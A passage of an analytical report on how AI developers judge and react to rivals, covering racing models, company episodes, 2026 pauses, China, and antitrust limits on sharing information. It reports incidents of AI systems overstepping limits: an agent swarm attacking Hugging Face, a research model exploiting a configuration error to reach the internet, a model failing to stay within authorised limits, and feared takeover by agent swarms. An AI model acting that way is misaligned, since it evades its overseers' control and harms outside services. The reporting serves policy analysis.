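Openness helps in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because disclosure exposes a broken promise in time for the other firm to react. It can do harm in the other two models, where firms learn different things. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, firms learn how capable a rival is before making a single decision, so neither can respond to what the other then does. *Racing to Ruin* varies how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and learning sooner does harm when firms also doubt that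 the rival is rational. A policy that published developers' capabilities but not whether they were slowing down could make a race between closely matched rivals more dangerous.

### What the models assume

Most of these results are for two competitors, but *Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can increase the danger. An agreement between two firms may also fail because a third has not joined it. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the only cost of a disaster is the firms' lost profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace their development.

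Both models also assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, though real developers may not. In the pacing example, a firm that thought the hazard was 0.01 would want to race, while one that thought it was 0.03 would prefer that both firms pace. Better information about each other's capabilities would not settle that disagreement. The models also treat the speed of safety research as fixed, so a firm cannot respond to a strong rival by investing more in safety to go faster without added risk.

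The models that include uncertainty about capability simplify it. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. Managers in the surveys and experiments often overlooked rivals or misread their reactions, and equilibrium models of this kind don't show how often AI developers would make the same mistakes.

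Nobody can measure the hazard, enmity or decisiveness of a real AI race well enough to tell which of these results applies. A disaster of the kind the models describe would also prevent any later race that could be compared with the first. Even clear evidence that developers were racing would fit several explanations, each calling for a different remedy. Developers might think the danger is low, prefer to go slower but expect their rivals to race, or suspect that rivals are hiding progress.

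## What AI developers have believed and done

AI companies have several times changed their plans soon after a rival released an impressive product, and in 2026 some slowed down while rivals carried on. The useful questions about each episode are what the company believed about its rival, what evidence it had, what it then did and what else could explain its behaviour. Leaked memos and executives' remarks give more direct evidence of beliefs than researchers have for most industries, but they come from people with reasons to influence what outsiders think.

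### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a similar system, LaMDA, but had not released it widely. CNBC reported that two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google executives told staff that the company had comparable technology but more to lose if a chatbot gave wrong answers (Elias, 2022, *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer*). Google's management had still declared a "code red" by 21 December, the New York Times reported (Grant and Metz, 2022, *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned more than 20 new products that year and a faster internal review of whether they were fair and ethical.

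Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

If the executives meant what they told staff, Google did not think OpenAI's technology was better than its own. ChatGPT's popularity had shown that people would use a chatbot despite its errors, and that they might use it instead of a search engine. Google had earlier had a reason to wait, because a chatbot could take users away from search pages with profitable advertising. That reason disappeared once a rival was going to take those users anyway. Google therefore competed harder after learning about demand and a threat to its main business, while its estimate of OpenAI's engineering may hardly have changed.

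### DeepSeek's cheaper model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, a figure that left out earlier research. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

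AI companies mostly drew the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X, said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases and argued that computing power mattered more than ever. Both conclusions can follow from the same evidence. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of reaching a given level of capability by 80%. A company that only wants to reach that level can spend 80% less, but one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals can't, because DeepSeek published its method and those rivals can use it too.

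The timing of the companies' next moves is weaker evidence that they were reacting to R1 than it first appears. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had shown the model in December, and Altman had said before R1 appeared that the release was a couple of weeks away. Meta announced on 24 January, four days after R1's release, that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025, far more than the year before. It is unlikely to have planned data centres on that scale in four days. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call the following week that it was too early to judge what DeepSeek meant for spending.

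Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought people were overrating DeepSeek. In an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that its model roughly matched American ones that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He still wanted the US government to restrict China's access to chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his view that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that a temporary lead could become a durable one. On this reasoning, action is warranted even against a rival that is behind, because a small change in the gap could have permanent effects. Anthropic would also gain commercially from limits on a competitor.

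### OpenAI's "code red"

Three years after Google's alarm over ChatGPT, OpenAI declared a "code red" over Google. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) describes an internal memo, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, in which Altman made improving ChatGPT the company's top priority. OpenAI put off work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman set up a daily call for the people in charge of improving ChatGPT and encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to that work.

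The evidence that Google was catching up was fairly good. Its newest Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on several industry tests, and Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Figures circulating at the time put November downloads at 100.8 million for ChatGPT and 67.8 million for Gemini. But Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini in OpenAI's own tests. He seems to have believed that the gap had narrowed but that OpenAI could still lead. Most contest models predict the greatest effort in that situation.

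OpenAI competed harder in one area by pulling back in others, so a researcher counting its product launches might have concluded that it was becoming less aggressive. The delay to advertising is more convincing evidence than the memo's language, because OpenAI was losing money and needed the revenue. But the delay was brief, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start testing advertisements.

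The memo may have had causes other than competition from Google. Users had complained that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model, had a cold tone and made mistakes with simple mathematics and geography. ChatGPT had already been under a "code orange", the next level of urgency down. According to Jacobs, Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions it could answer, all of which OpenAI might have pursued without pressure from Gemini. Naming a rival may also help a manager persuade staff to drop their other projects.

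### The risk of building too little

Executives have defended spending on data centres by arguing that building too little is riskier than building too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus capacity. On Meta's call the same month, Zuckerberg said he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than too late, because new projects take so long. In October 2025 he told investors that Meta was building early to prepare for the most optimistic forecasts of AI progress, and that its existing business could absorb the extra computing power if progress was slower.

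This argument doesn't require any belief about a rival. Suppose each unit of unused capacity costs a company 1 and each unit of demand it cannot serve costs it 4. The company should keep building until the chance of running short falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, it should build 80 units and expect to have too much capacity four times out of five.

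Competition strengthens the case for building more if customers who cannot get service switch permanently to a rival. If losing them raises the cost of each unit of shortage to 9, the company should build 90. This holds whether the rival's models are slightly better or slightly worse than its own, as long as they are good enough to keep those customers. The size of a company's data centres is therefore weak evidence of how capable it thinks its rivals are.

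The executives were also speaking to shareholders worried about the cost, so they had reason to stress the danger of spending less. Their point about reusing surplus capacity is sound for one company, but less reassuring if every company builds for the most optimistic forecast. They would then all be looking for other uses for their surplus at once, much like the shipowners who ordered too many ships in the same boom.

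### A safety policy that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

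There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If a company pauses while equally capable rivals continue, the same dangerous technology may arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause, with a more careful developer no longer in the lead. A company with a long lead can slow down without this happening. The condition also fits the models in which a leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is.

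But the company's decision now depends on an estimate of its rivals' capabilities, and it can see only what they have released. Suppose that a "significant" lead means six months and that a company's best system is eight months ahead of anything its rivals have released. If it suspects that they have unreleased systems three months better than their public ones, it will estimate its lead at five months and carry on. If its suspicion is wrong, it will have skipped a pause that its rule required. Two closely matched companies with the same rule would both carry on, however dangerous they thought their systems were. A company that wants to keep going also has a motive to judge its lead to be small.

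### Developers that held back

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the quiet weeks that followed to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

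In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal.

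A pause in training and a cancelled release affect rivals differently. A pause slows the company's progress. A company that cancels a release gives up sales but keeps the model, and its rivals then know less about what it can do. They may relax if they respond only to released products, or hurry if they assume the worst about what the company hasn't released.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They also acknowledged that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. OpenAI therefore seems to have paused because of what its own models had done, without assurance that its competitors would slow down too. It may have had little choice, since continuing to train a model that had just got past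 its restrictions could have led to a worse incident and a stronger reaction from governments.

Anthropic announced its own delay the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

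Anthropic expected its rivals to be close behind. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers were usually only a few months apart and that Chinese developers were seldom more than six to 12 months behind them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. He considered a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. If a lead of a few months is not significant, Anthropic held back even though its February policy, as Transformer described it, did not call for a pause.

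UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Meanwhile, the company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Amodei described these measures as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

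Less than four weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Both accounts could be accurate, because if a project that used to take 12 months now takes six, a six-week delay would extend it to only about seven and a half.

Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which critics of Amodei's essay took as a sign that Google was not slowing down. The launches are poor evidence that Google was exploiting its rivals' caution, because it must have been working on the models well before then and launched the last of them 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay.

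OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasons for these pauses concerned the danger of their own systems. Both companies described themselves as giving something up, and neither claimed that a rival was out of reach, so the pauses are not examples of strong rivals discouraging a company from competing. They show only that a company can hold back despite having strong rivals.

### The call to pace and the replies

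In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. He had also seen from the Hugging Face attack what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He argued that every leading developer should act as if the attack had been its own failure, because less serious incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

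His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

At first, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the step least likely to put it behind its rivals, because evaluators need not slow a company down. Amodei presented coordination as a way for developers to gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. One would expect this from a company that wanted to go slower but feared what its rivals would do, though a company that simply wanted credit for caution might have chosen the same step.

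The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, while other forces were still pushing them to go faster. Altman's promise meant more than Musk's post because outsiders could check whether OpenAI let the evaluators in.

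Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Separate delays might be enough if every company judged its own risks well, but they would not help a company that will wait only if its rivals do.

In July, two months before the essay, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had made a related proposal for a standards body that would test the most advanced models from every company. Siegler notes that other AI leaders endorsed it. Common tests would reduce one of the uncertainties OpenAI described, because each company would learn something about the standards its rivals had to meet.

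In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also gave an unusually open account of how a leading company affects its competitors. Anthropic's strategy is to make companies compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and claims those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

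The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to adopt better safety practices. Since Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, thezvi sees less reason to take the risk of leading. Both assume that developers work faster when a rival looks strong. Amodei is well placed to know, but he doesn't compare the other developers' pace with how fast they would have gone if Anthropic had been weaker.

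### Whether China is racing

American officials and executives often describe AI as a race against China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. President Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins overall. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

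Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect these statements and argue that China does not yet appear set on reaching superintelligence first. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues think some of them probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

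Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on the same goal. By then, Zhipu's latest model had narrowed the gap with the best American models.

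The two sides are partly talking about different things. A company can aim for AGI because it expects to sell it, even if its government has no plan to use superintelligence to dominate other countries. DeepSeek's hiring shows ambition and some ability to act on it, but not what the Chinese state intends. Chinese companies also let people download many of their models. That makes more sense if they are behind and want customers than if they are protecting a decisive secret, and they could stop if they took the lead.

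A government can also keep its intentions quiet. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to China's public behaviour. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who was ahead.

Some people think the United States should race because the technology is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the country could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate with China from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China accepts defeat without starting a war and the American government uses its lead for safety, which they consider doubtful. Trying to build the lead may also convince China that it has to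 race.

Amodei would slow American developers down and restrict Chinese developers' access to computing power. In his November essay he opposed stopping completely, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. According to Diario TI, he wants chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres to accompany any American safety rules. If these controls kept China further behind, American companies could slow down for longer without losing their lead. But the controls could also lead Chinese companies to invest more in making their own chips.

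### The German bomb that did not exist

The Manhattan Project began partly because its proponents overestimated a rival, Germany. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the historian Richard Rhodes recounts how refugee scientists who knew their former colleagues' abilities urged the American government to act. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead and warned that a delay of three months could be fatal.

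By then the German army had given up on building a bomb for that war. The historian Mark Walker explains in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that army officials decided early in 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the outcome. Germany continued research on a much smaller scale. Its scientists believed they were ahead of the Americans. When British officers told a group of them in August 1945 that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

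The Americans made an enormous effort because they overrated their rival, while the Germans underrated theirs and made a small one. This fits the idea that people try harder against a rival they think is strong. But the German decision also reflected shortages and the army's need for weapons it could use quickly, so a correct view of American progress might not have changed it.

American officials inferred from Germany's scientists, industry and access to uranium that it could build an atomic bomb, but this evidence did not show that anyone was building one. Outsiders who judge a secretive AI developer by its researchers and chips can make the same mistake of assuming that it is building whatever it could build.

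Better information did not end the Manhattan Project either, because people can have other reasons to finish a programme that began with a belief about a rival. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project once it was clear that there was no German rival, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had already spent most of its money and was close to success.

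### What public statements cannot prove

Companies can profit from describing their industry as a race. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote this as an example of the belief that a lead in AI could become permanent, but the claim also gave investors a reason to fund Anthropic quickly. In November 2026, Amodei said that the leading American developers were still rarely more than a few months apart.

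Talk of slowing down can also serve a company's interests. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch for these companies. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. The money may have made the delay easier to afford, although a company with new shareholders also has a motive to avoid bad news. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that rules only large developers can afford to follow would let them shut out newcomers.

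A company can gain from either kind of talk, so its sacrifices are better evidence than its statements. OpenAI postponed revenue in December 2025, and both companies lost training time in 2026. But a sacrifice shows only that the company had a strong reason. A firm that delays a model because it fears theft may look the same as one that delays it because it fears an accident.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists tend to obtain memos about emergencies rather than memos in which managers looked at a rival's product and decided to do nothing. Siegler adds that the companies prefer not to describe their competition as a race in public, so an executive's silence about a rival does not show indifference. Internal forecasts of rivals' progress, written before each decision and compared with what the rivals turned out to have, would be much better evidence, but the companies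 have not published them.

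## Whether the findings apply to AI developers

Most of the evidence comes from airlines, drug companies, small shops and students playing games for small sums. AI developers differ from these groups in several ways, and each difference affects how well different findings apply to them.

### How close the competitors are

Several models of competition predict that firms try hardest when they are evenly matched, as the leading AI developers appear to be. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into an index of what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 AI models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

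These figures count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so the company led for 194 straight days. Some leads were also too small to mean much. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.29, while the margin of uncertainty around each score was more than 11 points wide. Scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. In the May 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63, which would have put it in the lead when it was released in February. In the later figures it scored 155.07, below two models released two weeks before it. Leading developers may therefore not know which of them is ahead, even on public tests.

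Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The average lag is shorter partly because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. On a stricter test, the lag is six months. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch also found that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

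In the simplest patent race, a follower that can't overtake the leader never starts. Open-weight developers have kept going despite being months behind, so the discouragement effect seems weak among them. But an index of new models leaves out companies that gave up. Within weeks of releasing a strong model in March 2024, Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft and turned to serving businesses. It may have judged its rivals too strong or been unable to raise enough money.

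### What rivals can see

Nearly half of the salon managers in Kim's experiment could not name their main competitors. AI developers know who theirs are, and they can test a rival's product on the day it comes out. Findings on how firms respond to rivals' visible moves, mostly from studies of airlines, should therefore apply fairly well to AI product launches.

The findings apply less well to capabilities that developers keep private. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Public scores can also make a rival look too strong because, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its explanation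 of the index, developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

An AI system can have visible effects before its public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A competitor could have learned something about the model's ability from those disclosures without using it.

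Direct evidence about internal systems is still limited. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out risk assessments with developers in February and March 2026 and again between August and October. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it to answer three questions for the public:

- whether incidents inside the company point to misaligned AI, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems
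- whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress

The last question matters most to competitors because its answer would help them predict what the company will have next. But METR's coverage is uneven. It lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. It worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on 12 of them, which covered those companies' models. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without their involvement.

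Drug companies are the closest comparison, since they also do much of their research in private. But a drug company must eventually test its product on patients, and it usually announces when it abandons a drug. An AI developer can drop a failed project without telling anyone, so its rivals are more likely to hold wrong beliefs about it, and for longer.

### How much the winner takes

A contest for a single prize describes AI well only if the leader takes most of the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that it will. A company that moves first may secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and its customers may find it costly to switch, but a later company can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and face less uncertainty about regulation. Askell and colleagues also point out that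 AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead, and one that loses this year can try again next year.

Recent evidence supports both sides. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that demand for open models is soaring and that competitors catch up with each new release almost at once. If customers move to cheaper models that are nearly as good, coming first is worth less. But Anthropic reached that revenue while technical leads lasted only weeks, so customers may pay a lot for a small advantage, or stay with a supplier after it loses its lead.

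A lead could also become permanent if AI systems took over most AI research and each generation helped to build the next. Even a small chance of this could dominate a company's decision. Suppose that winning an ordinary round is worth 10, winning a round that secures a permanent lead is worth 1,000, and the company sees a 5% chance that this round is the decisive one. Winning is then worth 59.5 on average, nearly six times its ordinary value. Two companies with the same view of a rival's capability could therefore respond very differently if one of them puts that chance at zero.

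The finding that laggards drop out applies less strongly to AI while second place is profitable, but it could apply more strongly if one developer's lead starts to grow. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to leave a single company in charge.

### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Only part of that money is for developing AI models, since much of the computing capacity serves cloud customers and Amazon also builds warehouses.

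Companies commit to much of this spending in advance. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, although many of these agreements take effect in stages and OpenAI may never spend the full amount. A company that opens a data centre in 2026 may have planned it in 2024, when different models were in the lead, so spending in 2026 can't be assumed to be a response to rivals' 2026 models. Once a company has paid for a data centre, it saves little by giving up, so bad news about its position should discourage it less.

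Developers' spending can rise together because of investors or suppliers, even if no developer is responding to a rival. When investors are enthusiastic about AI, every developer can raise money more easily. An increase in chip production can also raise all developers' spending. Suppose that 100 AI chips are produced and three developers buy 40, 30 and 30 of them. If production rises to 150 and each keeps its share, each will buy 50% more. In a shortage, a developer might order early to keep chips from its rivals, whatever it thought of their models.

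Bustamante and Frésard found that firms followed competitors' investment most in concentrated industries and when they were small and poorly informed. Some AI developers fit that description. But the researchers needed data on thousands of companies to separate the influence of competitors from shocks that affected them all, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Spending data are therefore weaker evidence of what AI developers believe about their rivals than of what firms in the studied industries believed.

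### Shared harm, governments and founders

When a DC-10 crashed in 1974, its competitors gained customers, but a serious AI accident might harm every developer through new laws, lost trust or the damage itself. This shared harm is the condition most likely to reverse a finding. A company that would otherwise race a strong rival to market might slow down if the rival's haste could hurt it too, or it might cut its own safety work to stay ahead.

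Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety:

- they trust one another
- they share large gains if all of them cooperate
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains little by cheating
- all of them suffer if nobody cooperates

Shared harm helps with the last of these, but a close race undermines two others. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 was nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch's index, so a company that slows down alone risks losing its position, and one that cheats may gain the lead.

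Government involvement is not unique to AI. European governments lent Airbus money to develop the A380, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that the loans were subsidies. In AI, a government that sees the technology as vital to national security may keep a lagging company in the race, which would weaken the discouragement effect. It may also hold a foreign company back, as the United States does with controls on chip exports. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model of pacing might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between firms.

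Several AI companies also have founders with strong convictions about the technology and who should control it, whereas most economic models assume that firms care only about profit. A founder who believes that a rival's victory would be a disaster has what the safety models call high enmity. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 5, two rivals who know they are equal face a 56% chance of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and a 20% chance when it is 0.5. Strong convictions can also favour caution. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, which could make cooperation harder.

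| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | AI developers | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Most studies mix close and distant rivals | Leaders within weeks or months of each other | Greater effort against an equal probably carries over |
| Visibility | Airlines' routes and salons' prices are public; drug trials are partly so | Products are public, internal systems mostly hidden | Carries over for launches, weakens for research |
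| Prize | A patent may go to one winner; airlines and salons share customers | Several sell successfully, but a lead might become permanent | Dropping out weakens, unless leads start to grow |
| Money | Mostly the firms' own budgets | Vast, committed early, dependent on investors and chips | Spending becomes a weaker sign of belief |
| Shared harm | Usually absent; a rival's accident may help | Possibly severe | May reverse |
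| Governments | Present for aircraft, minor for salons | Support some companies and restrict others | Discouragement weakens where a government backs the laggard |
| Founders' convictions | Little studied; students play for small sums | Strong and varied | Predictions based on profit weaken in either direction |

### Verified information about rivals

If developers often misjudge one another, an outside body could give them reliable information by examining each company's internal systems and reporting to the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but giving evaluators access does not determine what rivals would learn.

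The best argument for disclosure is that it could correct overestimates of rivals. Americans overestimated the German bomb project and later the Soviet missile force, and both mistakes led to large programmes. Better information can change what firms do. The salons in Kim's study changed their prices, but the Ethiopian firms were not willing to pay more for training after learning about their competitors' training.

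Disclosure is also better at confirming that a system exists than at proving that one doesn't. An evaluator who tests a company's best model can report how good it is. To assure a suspicious rival that the company has nothing better, the evaluator might need to account for all of the company's large training runs, including any on rented computers.

Accurate information about rivals could make matters worse in a close race. In models of risky races, learning of a near tie can lead both sides to cut safety when a small advantage decides the outcome. In a laboratory experiment by Messick and Thorngate, players also chose the competitive option far more often when they could see their opponent's earnings as well as their own. The game involved no risk of an accident, so the result is evidence about rivalry but not about safety. Still, a detailed ranking of AI companies' internal models would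 similarly let them see their rivals' scores, which are often too close to tell apart.

Information can also help firms avoid competing. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual producers of ready-mixed concrete charged, hoping to increase competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. A secret discount may win customers before rivals notice, but publication let rivals see the discounts. AI developers would find it harder to coordinate on price than concrete producers, because concrete is a simple product that a few local firms sell. Coordinating on the pace of development might be easier, since each company could watch a few large training runs.

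### What competition authorities allow

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn most strongly against exchanging pricing plans, current and future capacity, commercial strategy and the features of future products. Exchanging such information can be unlawful even if nobody shows that it raised prices. Passing the same sensitive details through a third party does not make the exchange lawful. Exchanging information raises less concern under the guidelines if it is public, old or combined so that nobody can identify individual companies.

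American authorities offer less guidance on information exchanges than they used to. In 2023 the Justice Department withdrew policy statements describing exchanges it would not normally challenge. The statements concerned health care, but companies in other industries had relied on them. To qualify, a third party had to collect the information, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

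Those conditions fit poorly with what pacing requires. The frontier has barely five American developers, and the lead on Epoch's index would typically change about twice in three months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company is less tempted to race in secret if its rival will find out soon. The most useful information would therefore be recent and specific to one company, the kind that most worries competition authorities.

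An evaluator could reduce this conflict by telling rivals only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit. American nuclear power companies have an arrangement somewhat like this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants but does not publish the grades. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have threatened them all. But most served separate regions and hardly competed, so they had little to gain from a rival's secrets.

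### Would pacing be a cartel?

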